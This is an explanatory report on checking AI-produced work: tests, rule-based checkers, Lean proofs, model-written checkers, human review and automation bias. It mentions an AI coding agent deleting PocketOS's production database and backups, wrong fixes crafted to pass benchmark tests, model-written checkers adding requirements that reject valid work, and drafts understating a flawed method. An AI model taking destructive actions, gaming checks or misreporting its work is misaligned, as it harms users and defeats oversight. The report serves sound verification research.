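A program that runs the work or checks it against fixed rules can find errors that a panel of models misses by reading. Persuasive explanations don't influence it, and it normally gives the same verdict every time. Model judges are less consistent. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of the official checkers of six benchmarks. In one benchmark, MCP-Atlas, the model judge changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks.

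But a program can only check what someone has stated exactly. If that differs from what people wanted, wrong work can pass every time.

| Check | What goes in | What a pass guarantees | Where an error can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Code, inputs and expected results | The code gave the expected results on those inputs | Untested inputs, or requirements without a test |
| Rule-based program | The work and a fixed rule, often with a reference answer | The work has the property that the rule measures | The rule measures the wrong property or misreads the work |
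| Proof checker | A formal statement, its definitions and a proof | The statement follows from the definitions and axioms | The statement or a definition doesn't mean what people intended |

### Passing a weak specification

Suppose a teacher wants a program that sorts exam scores, and the specification requires the result to be in ascending order. The first three lines of the Python code below are the program, and the last two run it on one list and test the result.

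```
def sort_scores(scores):
    unique = set(scores)
    return sorted(unique)
out = sort_scores([70, 90, 70])
assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(out, out[1:]))
```

The result is [70, 90], which is in order, so the test passes. But one student's score has disappeared, because a Python set keeps only one copy of each value. Trying more lists would not help, since everything this program returns is in order, and even a mathematical proof covering every possible list would only confirm that. The specification should also require the output to contain the same scores as the input, each the same number of times. With that requirement added, the test would fail on the list in the example.

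Tests against a complete specification can still miss the fault if the inputs are poorly chosen. With a list that has no repeated scores, such as [70, 90, 80], the faulty code would meet both requirements. A proof would avoid this problem because it covers all inputs, but it would still check only the requirements that someone wrote down.

### Benchmark tests that accept wrong fixes

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, asks models to fix real software bugs and runs tests to decide whether each fix works. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated attacker looked for wrong fixes that would pass these tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and for 18.4% on the first attempt. *Veritas* reports a simpler method on another benchmark, DeepSWE. In 36 of 106 tasks, the correct fix still got full marks after the auditors removed one part of it.

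These figures count tasks where at least one wrong fix can pass, so the share of ordinary wrong fixes that pass may be much lower. MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, provides a closer measure. According to Gupta and Joshi, its original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a more thorough set rejected, but only about half of those programs turned out to be wrong, so the thorough tests had evidently rejected some correct programs.

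Asking a model for more tests doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the SWE-bench study, 61.9% of the tests that models wrote for repairs rejected the correct fix. A useful test for a bug fails on the faulty code and passes on the repaired code. In *Beyond QASecClaw* (2026), a model read the source files of a small software library, with no hint of where the bug was, and proposed tests. None of them met that standard.

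### Rules that misread the work

Rule-based programs that compare a final answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of four configurations of common mathematics checkers. Depending on the configuration, the checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference but written differently. The same audit found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

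A small programming mistake can make an automated checker very lenient. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a mathematics checker deliberately built to look for the reference number anywhere in the response, not just in the final answer. It accepted 83.2% of the wrong answers the researchers generated, while a strict version accepted none. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a real checker that graded a figure the submitted program had reported about itself, when it should have recalculated the figure from the program's output.

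The most detailed audit, from August 2026, examined a test of whether models can follow several instructions at once, such as avoiding the letter "j" or writing exactly 50 words. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) reviewed all 55,962 failures that 30 rule-based checkers had reported in an earlier version of the test and traced 5,733 of them (10.2%) to discrepancies in the checking.

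About 65% of these involved notes that models had added to their answers. For example, a model would write an essay without the letter "j" and then add a note that it had avoided "j", and the checker counted the note as part of the essay. The model arguably did break the rule, but other cases are clearer. Some checkers read the formatting symbol at the start of a heading as the first letter of the text. For 106 of 189 logic puzzles, the clues allowed more than one solution, but the checker accepted only one.

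To exclude the notes, the test now asks models to put their final answer between markers. Some models quoted this instruction before answering, and the program extracted the quotation instead of the answer, which affected at least 7,581 scores. Another fault concerned the format of the puzzle solutions, and correcting it would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate on the puzzles from 15% to 59%. Vasileva fixed both faults before the final analysis.

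Auditing the answers that failed a check can reveal only those that were wrongly rejected, so Vasileva also examined the answers that passed. When the instruction was to include a certain number of code blocks, 82.4% of the passing answers contained empty blocks, because the rule counted blocks without requiring code in them.

Faults in the surrounding software can be just as damaging. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), the researchers discovered after their experiment that their system had not supplied the inputs some tests needed. Of 323 tests they had counted as invalid, 282 had failed for this reason on every program, including the correct reference program. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (2026) lists ten defects in the scripts and prompts that decided whether an automated project's tasks had passed. The project's own test system missed all ten, and an independent tester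 found them.

### Checkers written by models

If models could write good checking programs, a team could have a new one for every task. In October, *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this on 222 tasks, which involved calling software tools, changing a database or similar environment, or fixing bugs. Each of 19 models received the instructions and environment that a solver would get, and wrote a program to judge any proposed solution. The programs were then run on 4,993 hidden solutions, including valid ones that took unusual approaches and invalid ones designed to trick the checker.

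| Model that wrote the checkers | Invalid solutions rejected | Valid solutions accepted | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.6% | 67.4% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.3% | 67.7% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 83.2% | 70.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.3% | 56.5% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.2% | 65.5% | 44.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 89.5% | 21.1% | 10.6 |

The last column is the quantity *c* + *s* − 1 from the formula for verifier gain, in percentage points. Across all 19 models, the checkers failed to reject between 3.7% and 20.8% of invalid solutions, and failed to accept between 29.8% and 78.9% of valid ones. A few of these failures were crashes or missing verdicts. The checkers did best on tool calls, where they accepted 79.2% of valid solutions on average, compared with 40.2% for bug fixes and 27.7% for changes to an environment.

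Checkers that rejected every solution to their task produced 88% to 96% of all wrong rejections in the records of nine models. They also inflate the rejection rates in the table. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 of the 222 checkers rejected every solution. The other checkers produced less than 7% of the wrong rejections, so they accepted nearly all valid solutions. Testing each checker on one known-correct solution would have identified those that reject everything.

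The models tested their checkers, but often in ways that couldn't reveal the fault. In one banking task, the solver had to record why a customer was closing a credit card. GPT-6 Astra's checker rejected any solution that used an operation missing from its list of permitted ones. The list left out a harmless query about the customer's past disputes. The task allowed this query and all nine valid solutions used it, so the checker rejected them all. The model's own trial solution didn't use the query, so it couldn't reveal the error. The trial solution also never passed, because the model had used up its allowance of test runs.

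Yin and colleagues traced the failures of 16 such checkers to requirements that the model had added to the task. For eight, the model had tested only solutions that met the added requirement, and for the other eight, no trial solution ever passed. They chose these cases to explain failures, so the even split doesn't measure how common each problem is. Setting GPT-6 Astra to reason harder barely changed its overall scores.

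The benchmarks' own checkers weren't reliable either. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because of faults in the original material. For 35 of these, the software counted skipped tests as passes. In another, the test was meant to check whether a web page triggered an alert, but it passed if the browser failed to start.

### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A model that grades an ordinary written proof may overlook a gap or fill it in silently, whereas Lean rejects the incomplete step. A proof that passes establishes the formal statement, but, as Gupta and Joshi note, that statement may not express the intended problem.

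Lean lets an author mark steps as unproved and add extra axioms, which are assumptions that need no proof, so both need checking before anyone relies on a pass. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that its proof has no unproved steps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, argued that every added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". The checker can also be faulty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since patched, that made Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem.

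Software can confirm that a proof has no unproved steps or extra axioms, but someone still has to read the statement to check that it says what was intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A straightforward way to write this in Lean uses the "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the resulting statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but will not accept any proof of it.

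A misstatement is more dangerous when it makes the problem easier. The mathematician John Baez describes an example from the many problems Paul Erdős left open. Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, found a trivial proof for problem 480 because the formal version of the problem contained an error. The proof was valid, but it did not solve the problem Erdős had posed. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems with 4,833 findings, including statements that are trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

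Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves a corollary of the paper's results. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that OpenAI had.

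A correct formal proof also doesn't show that the written argument is sound. A model asked to translate a proof into Lean may prove the theorem a different way when the original argument doesn't work. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and found that the two don't correspond. The difference matters to anyone who wants to learn the written argument or reuse part of it, but not to someone who only needs to know whether the formal theorem is true.

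### The classification of finite simple groups

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, and their classification lists them all in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff, directing dozens of AI agents, turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

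The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions in theorems, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Expert readers had left these errors in the literature for decades, which is strong evidence that mechanical checking catches errors that even very careful readers miss.

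The statement has been checked less thoroughly than the proof. It depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully. According to the post, the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system could prove the theorem. If a wrong definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and Lean would have accepted no proof.

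That argument doesn't cover definitions that are too broad. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list, so defining an entry too broadly makes the theorem easier to prove. An entry that matched every group would make it trivial. A reader therefore mainly has to check that the definitions aren't too broad. Reading 5,600 lines is a lot of work, but far less than reading 43.1 million.

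### Formal specifications written by models

Programmers can prove things about software in the same way if they have a formal specification of what it should do. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) reported in January on how well models write these specifications. They used 110 short programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, each with a description in words and some tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 worked in parallel and revised their work after each error report. They produced a version that passed the verifier for 98.2% of the programs.

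The researchers then compared the models' specifications with those of experts and found them logically equivalent for 106 of the 110 programs. Of the other four, three allowed inputs that the description ruled out, and one was stricter than the description.

One of the programs searches a list for a value and returns its position, or −1 if the value is absent. In one attempt, Claude wrote two requirements. If the result is −1, the value must be absent, and if the result is 0 or more, it must be a position where the value occurs. Both are correct, but neither covers results below −1, so a program that always returned −2 would satisfy them without searching the list.

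The tests caught this because Dafny checks them against the specification rather than the code. The verifier couldn't prove from the two requirements that a search for a missing value returns −1. The researchers also added tests that should fail, to catch specifications that are too strict. For example, the value 3 occurs at positions 0 and 3 in the list [3, 2, 1, 3], and the description allows either answer. If the verifier can prove that the answer must be 0, the specification is too strict. Tests of this kind exposed all four faulty specifications, and Claude then corrected them.

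The 96.4% agreement with experts is probably higher than a team would see in practice, because nearly all the specifications had already passed a good set of tests, and the programs were correct and averaged only 23 lines. All four faulty specifications were consistent with the code, which suggests that a model shown faulty code might write a specification that matches the faulty behavior.

### Moving the review to the specification

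When a requirement can be stated exactly, a program should check it, and a model's opinion on the same point adds little. The reviewer's time is better spent on the specification. For the exam scores, a reviewer could ask what wrong program would still return a list in ascending order. A program that returns an empty list would pass, and noticing this helps the reviewer identify the missing requirement. The reviewer can also ask what correct work the check would reject, to find faults like the incomplete list of banking operations.

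Models can help with both questions, because running code can test the defects they suggest. In the *Veritas* audit, a model read the source code of each checking program and wrote submissions meant to get a wrong verdict. The auditors counted only the defects they confirmed by running code. *Omokage* (2026) did something similar for programs that run on graphics chips. After a test program checked each solution, a model looked for bugs on permitted inputs that the tests didn't cover. This turned up 56 bugs that the researchers could reproduce, and a human reviewer decided which were serious enough to fail the solution. False alarms do little harm here, since running the code usually shows whether a bug is real. Each confirmed bug can also become a permanent test.

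No program can confirm that a formal statement means what a mathematician intended, but models can narrow down what a person has to read. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, had one AI agent compare selected parts of Anthropic's proof with the papers they were based on, and a second agent challenge the first one's report. Many intermediate results differed from the published versions, for example by covering only the special case the proof needed. None of the differences Asher investigated was a mathematical error.

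Here too, the reviewer should start from the original request, because a model that misunderstands the task may make the same mistake in the work, the specification and the tests.

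## Human review alongside an automated check

Many organisations have a person approve work that an automated check has already passed. Like a second model, that person helps only by catching errors the first check missed. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the same point about doctors who use language models for second opinions.

The checker in the earlier worked example misses 200 of 1,000 errors. Suppose a reviewer who read the accepted work without seeing the checker's verdict would catch 40% of those, leaving 120. If the reviewer sees the verdict first and catches half as many, 160 remain. If the reviewer always agrees with the checker, all 200 remain, and the organisation wrongly believes it has a second check.

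### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from confirmation bias, the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The two can work together, as when a reviewer accepts the machine's answer and then looks for reasons to keep it.

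If an automated check is right more often than the reviewer, deferring to it makes the reviewer more accurate, so deference isn't always a bias. It does harm when reviewers stop correcting errors they would have noticed alone.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI had given it. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, researchers report that nurses in their study, who assessed patients with AI predictions, did not reliably recognise wrong predictions. They think this happened because the predictions changed how the nurses reasoned about the patient, not because the nurses were careless or had chosen to leave the decision to the AI. If so, telling reviewers to be careful will not help much.

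### Fewer corrections at the same overall accuracy

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measurement of this effect on safety-related tasks. Sampura Research led the study, with co-authors from Stanford, the UK AI Security Institute and several other institutions. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online, on 3,957 items with known answers. The tasks included deciding whether an agent's plan was safe, whether a model was being deceptive, and which answer to a factual question was right.

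Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from the model Sonnet, in random order, each with a short rationale. A third group worked through subtasks prepared by Gemini, which had already filled in its high-confidence answers. For each item, the researchers took the most common answer among three people. The whole-number figures below are derived from other rates in the study.

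| Type of help | Items | People alone | People with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| | Sonnet right | 76% | 84% |
| | Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | All | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| | Gemini right | 78% | 89% |
| | Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Sonnet alone answered 65.3% of the items correctly and got about 1,370 wrong. People working alone got about 500 of those right, while people who saw Sonnet's candidate answers got about 280 right. Seeing the candidate answers hardly changed people's overall accuracy, because those who saw them did better on the items that Sonnet had got right. In a straightforward safety task, people working alone also recognised more of the unsafe plans (89.7%) than people who saw candidate answers (81.2%) or worked through subtasks (84.9%).

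Help from a model also made people's errors more like the model's. On the test items, unassisted people's errors correlated with a model's at 0.41, while Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60. An unassisted group of three was therefore a more independent second check than another leading model. The rates in the table imply that the correlation between people's errors and Sonnet's rose from about 0.39 to 0.62 when people saw Sonnet's candidates. By this measure, people who saw them were no more independent of Sonnet than Gemini was.

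Seeing alternatives did not help people much. On deception items where Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right, only 11% of the people who chose a listed candidate chose the right one, even though the screen did not show which was Sonnet's top answer. The subtasks were often already answered when people saw them. On one cultural knowledge dataset, Gemini had filled in 96% of them, so people were mostly reviewing its work.

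These comparisons don't prove that the help caused the loss. The three conditions were separate studies, and the records don't show that people were assigned to them at random. The assistants also lacked web search, which the benchmarked models had for two of the datasets. On one of those datasets, people who saw candidate answers scored 26.3 points lower than people alone. On questions about when different treatment of groups is fair, scores were over 30 points higher with either kind of help.

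A smaller study earlier in 2026, with several of the same researchers, did not find the loss. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed people a model's two most likely answers to the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right and did not change significantly on those it got wrong. But people working alone answered only 28.4% of the questions the model got wrong correctly, so they had few correct answers to lose.

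### Faster and more accurate review of court cases

A July 2026 study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, had a much better result. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had granted a default judgment, which is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond. In 4% of the cases, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, and in 10% the court should have awarded less.

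The researchers built an assistant that reads the filings, about 55 pages per case, and recommends whether to find each of seven legal requirements satisfied. Each recommendation cites quotations or tables, with a link to the page. The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. With it, accuracy on the average requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, or 6.0%, and the students worked 25.9% faster.

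Most cases met most requirements, so this accuracy figure depends heavily on false alarms. The students with the assistant wrongly rejected fewer cases in two of the three categories of defect. The effect on missed errors is estimated from a small number of defects.

| Type of defect | Number | Caught without the assistant | Caught with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent the judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% |
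| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Plaintiff could correct the filing | 44 | 86% | 89% |

The students caught 57 of these 73 defects without the assistant and 65 with it. Six of the eight extra catches involved a plaintiff who had asked for more than the original complaint allowed. Speed may explain some of the gain, because the website marked any requirement still unfinished after ten minutes as satisfied. In a defective case, that would count as a missed error.

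The students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but generally fewer than the students who reviewed the same requirements without the assistant. In both studies, people corrected fewer AI errors when they had seen the AI's answer, though the difference was small in the court study.

### How often the assistant is wrong

The opposite headlines may come mostly from the accuracy of the assistants. Let *a* be the share of items the assistant gets right, *g* the gain in the reviewer's accuracy on those items, and *l* the loss on the others. Then

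change in overall accuracy = *a* × *g* − (1 − *a*) × *l*

For Sonnet's candidates, *a* was 65.3%, *g* was 7.3 points and *l* was 16.1 points, which gives the measured change of −0.8 points. With the same *g* and *l*, help would raise overall accuracy if the assistant were right more than 69% of the time. The court assistant was right on 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the requirement, averaging about 93%. Putting 93% into the formula gives a gain of 5.7 points, close to the 5.3 that Worledge and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, because the law students were far more accurate to begin with. But the calculation shows that the same behaviour can look harmless or harmful depending on how often the assistant is wrong.

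The right measure also depends on the person's role. If the person makes the decision and the AI advises, overall accuracy is a reasonable measure. If the AI's answer stands unless the person objects, the person is useful mainly for correcting the AI's errors. An AI that is right 93% of the time makes 70 errors in 1,000 decisions. At the rates for Sonnet's candidates, reviewers would correct about 26 of those errors working alone and 14 after seeing the AI's answers, even though seeing the answers improved their overall accuracy.

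### Evidence or a verdict

The court assistant always gave citations along with its recommendation, so the study can't show whether the citations helped. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) varied what people saw when judging whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Separate groups of about 72 people saw different parts of this output. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It was right on 60.5% of those, while people working without it were right on 69.3%.

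Only the version that showed search results and selected quotations, without reasoning or a verdict, significantly improved overall accuracy, to 73.3%. When the fact-checker was right, people with this evidence scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for people alone. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing the evidence, reasoning and verdict together raised accuracy to about 86% when the fact-checker was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those working alone when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. With a verdict alone, the drop in accuracy when the fact-checker was wrong was not statistically significant.

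The likely reason is that a quotation remains useful even when the conclusion drawn from it is wrong, because the reader can notice that it concerns a different year or person. A fluent explanation can make the reader miss the same mismatch, much as the author's reasoning sways models used as checkers.

The benefit disappeared in a later round, after many of the raters had practised the task. People working without assistance now scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer helped them on the low-confidence sentences, and the full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A team that tests its review screen only on new staff could therefore keep a feature that makes experienced reviewers less accurate.

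### Research that confirms a wrong answer

A reviewer who has already seen the machine's answer can still be misled by it, even with access to evidence. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Each person read a long answer by GPT-4 and could then research the question online. Half of the freelancers also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

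The guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. In the fact-checking study, the people who benefited from evidence had not seen a verdict. Seeing the model's answer before the evidence is a plausible cause of the difference, though perhaps not the only one, since the tasks and models also differed. Someone who has just read a persuasive case for one answer is likely to search for terms from that case and find pages that support it.

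Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment in which people talking to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. They suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. For example, a person who knows the answers to 40% of two-option questions and guesses the rest would score 70% on average. If a model is right on 75% of the questions, whether or not the person knows the answer, a person who follows it only when they don't know would score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75, or 85%. This is higher than either would score alone, even though the person catches no errors on the questions they couldn't already answer. If the model also knew everything the person knows, the person would add nothing to its score.

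Transcripts from the experiment fit this account. On factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. This may also be because harder questions take longer. The strategy would not have worked on questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full, and the researchers found no relationship between conversation length and correctness on those questions.

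### Planted errors shown to experts

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured how well experts notice an AI judge's wrong scores after giving their own. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 teaching videos and scored each one from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw the AI's score and reasons, recorded how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones at least two points away. They told participants that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors.

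Counting each expert's response separately, the experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. If 10% of an AI's scores were wrong, a reviewer with these rates would reduce the error rate among accepted scores only to about 6.5%. The experts caught 55% of errors that were off by four points, but 29% of those off by two. They noticed 51% of undeserved praise and 40% of undeserved criticism. The AI's own errors are probably harder to notice, because the researchers had removed any planted error that an expert couldn't verify from the video.

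Missing a planted error did little harm, because the experts rarely changed their own scores. They revised 21% of their scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. Of the revisions after a planted error, only 17% moved towards the false score. Writing down their judgements first probably helped the experts keep them, but confirming this would require a comparison with people who skipped that first round.

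The same reluctance is harmful when the AI is right. One biology video wrongly placed DNA copying in prophase, a stage of cell division, when it happens earlier. All 12 experts accepted the explanation in the first round, but the AI judge flagged the mistake. For the scores the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's comments. That gain is uncertain because the person who set the reference scores had also read the comments. Against references based only on the experts' first scores, the gain shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

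### Human decision points in AI-assisted research

A person can also review a project at several stages, making each decision before later results can influence it. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested this on 280 complete runs of AI-assisted social science. In some runs, a model chose the question, wrote the analysis code and drafted the paper without interruption. In the others, fixed programs handled the data and statistics, and a researcher had to approve the question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the final paper. In the 200 runs of the main experiment, 72% of the uninterrupted runs had a critical failure, compared with 16% of the others.

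Much of that difference comes from the fixed programs. The other 80 runs tested the two features separately, with 20 runs for each combination.

| | Human approval required | No human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| Code written by the model | 45% failed | 70% failed |

Overall, 13 of 40 runs failed with human approval and 21 of 40 failed without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The fixed programs had a clearer effect, with 11 failures when they were used and 23 when they were not.

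Zhu and colleagues also counted a run as a success if the researcher refused to approve a flawed paper. In the main experiment, 35% of the runs with human approval lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect, but only 16% counted as failures. The approvals therefore seem to have worked largely by stopping bad papers, and the 84% of runs that counted as successes did not all produce sound research.

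One run shows how a person and a program can catch what model reviewers play down. The system tried to estimate how a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents. The method assumes that the two groups were following similar trends before the scheme began. A fixed statistical test showed that they were not, but the early drafts understated the problem and treated it as repairable. The researcher saw the test result and refused to approve the paper.

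### Double-checking medicines

For decades, hospital nurses have had a colleague confirm the drug and dose before they give certain medicines. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observational data in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the second nurse already knew what the first had found. Those checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

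A nurse who hears "five milligrams, correct?" while looking at a syringe has to contradict a colleague to report a problem. Under the independent procedure that the review recommends, the second nurse works out the dose from the original order and checks the prepared medicine against it. The two nurses compare results only after that.

Evidence for double-checking in general is weak. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines after a single check and 2.12 after a double check. By those figures, the second nurse stopped less than a third of the errors that would have reached a patient. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* describes an earlier systematic review that found too little evidence to say that double-checking lowers error rates. Most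 of the studies in that review had not defined independent checking or measured whether nurses did it, so they provide little evidence of how well an independent check would work. A second check can also weaken the first if each nurse counts on the other to notice a mistake.

### Invented cases in a court order

Something similar can happen between lawyers and judges. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case in the US state of Georgia, the trial court's order relied on two cases that do not exist. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025), a lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge to sign, as is common in many state courts. Neither the lawyer nor the judge caught the invented cases. Legal AI Governance's *Shahid v. Esaam* reports that 11 of the 15 citations in the same lawyer's briefs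 were also fabricated. In June 2025 the appeals court cancelled the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and imposed a $2,500 penalty on the lawyer.

Looking up each case would have exposed the problem and takes no legal judgement, but the judge received a finished order and had only to decide whether to sign it. Finding the error does not always undo the harm. ABA Journal's *Appeals court upholds trial order citing fake cases* describes a California dispute over custody of a pet dog, in which the losing side had itself drafted the order with the invented cases. The appeals court let the order stand because that side did not object until much later.

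Reviewers also need enough time to check each item properly. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the condition as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items, *L* the time needed to review one properly and *C* the time available. The Los Angeles court receives up to 30,000 debt requests a year that need manual review, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, or up to 2,000 hours a year. The research assistants who audited such cases for Worledge and colleagues took 14.1 minutes per case. At that rate, 30,000 requests would take about 7,000 hours. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners with fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents were less likely to be valid.

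### Own judgement first, machine verdict last

To stay independent, a reviewer should read the request and the work, and record a judgement with reasons, before seeing the machine's verdict or the author's explanation. For a medicine, this means working out the dose from the original order. The experts in the teaching study followed this procedure and rarely moved towards a false score afterwards.

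The reviewer then looks at the evidence, such as source passages, search results or test output, and updates the judgement. A model can find the passages, but the reviewer needs the full source in case the model left something out. The reviewer should also look for evidence against their own view, because research can make people surer of a wrong answer.

The machine's verdict comes last, and a disagreement doesn't show who is right. Unassisted people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items that Shi and colleagues tested, while the reverse was true on 15.5%. Always siding with the people would have added slightly more errors than it removed, so someone has to settle the disagreement from the evidence. Like a model checker, the reviewer should withdraw an objection only if evidence answers it.

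None of these studies tested the whole sequence. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to make an initial decision first. But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing, a set of techniques for making people question their first impression, did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. Although that trial predates today's language models, it is a reason to test whether the procedure works before relying on it.

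Judging the work unaided first also gives up some of the time an assistant saves. A court attorney with four minutes can't read 55 pages before seeing the assistant's output. The assistant could instead find the relevant passages but hide its recommendation until the attorney has decided. This would keep much of the time saving, since the students in the court study saved the most time on requirements that meant searching several pages for a specific fact.

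Written instructions are unlikely to get reviewers to make their own judgement before seeing the automated verdict, since few of the nurses' double checks were independent. Review software can enforce this order by hiding the verdict until the reviewer has saved a judgement.

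## Where to place a check, and how to measure what it misses

A check can prevent harm only if it runs before the harm occurs. The team that relies on it also needs an estimate of how many errors it misses.

### Gates and later scans

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the agent had misinterpreted a routine task and that the outage lasted 30 hours. The hosting company, Railway, later said it had restored the data, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Nobody could have read a log and stepped in within nine seconds, so only a gate, which holds an action until it passes a check, could have prevented the outage.

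A later scan can still limit how often a mistake recurs. Suppose an agent sends 20 wrong invoices a day and a scan runs once a week. By the first scan, 140 wrong invoices have gone out. If the scan has an independent 80% chance of catching each one, it will almost certainly catch some, and the team can stop the agent. But if all 140 come from one misunderstanding that the checker shares, the scan may miss every one. Anthropic's search of old transcripts also found incidents only after they happened, in one case about seven months later.

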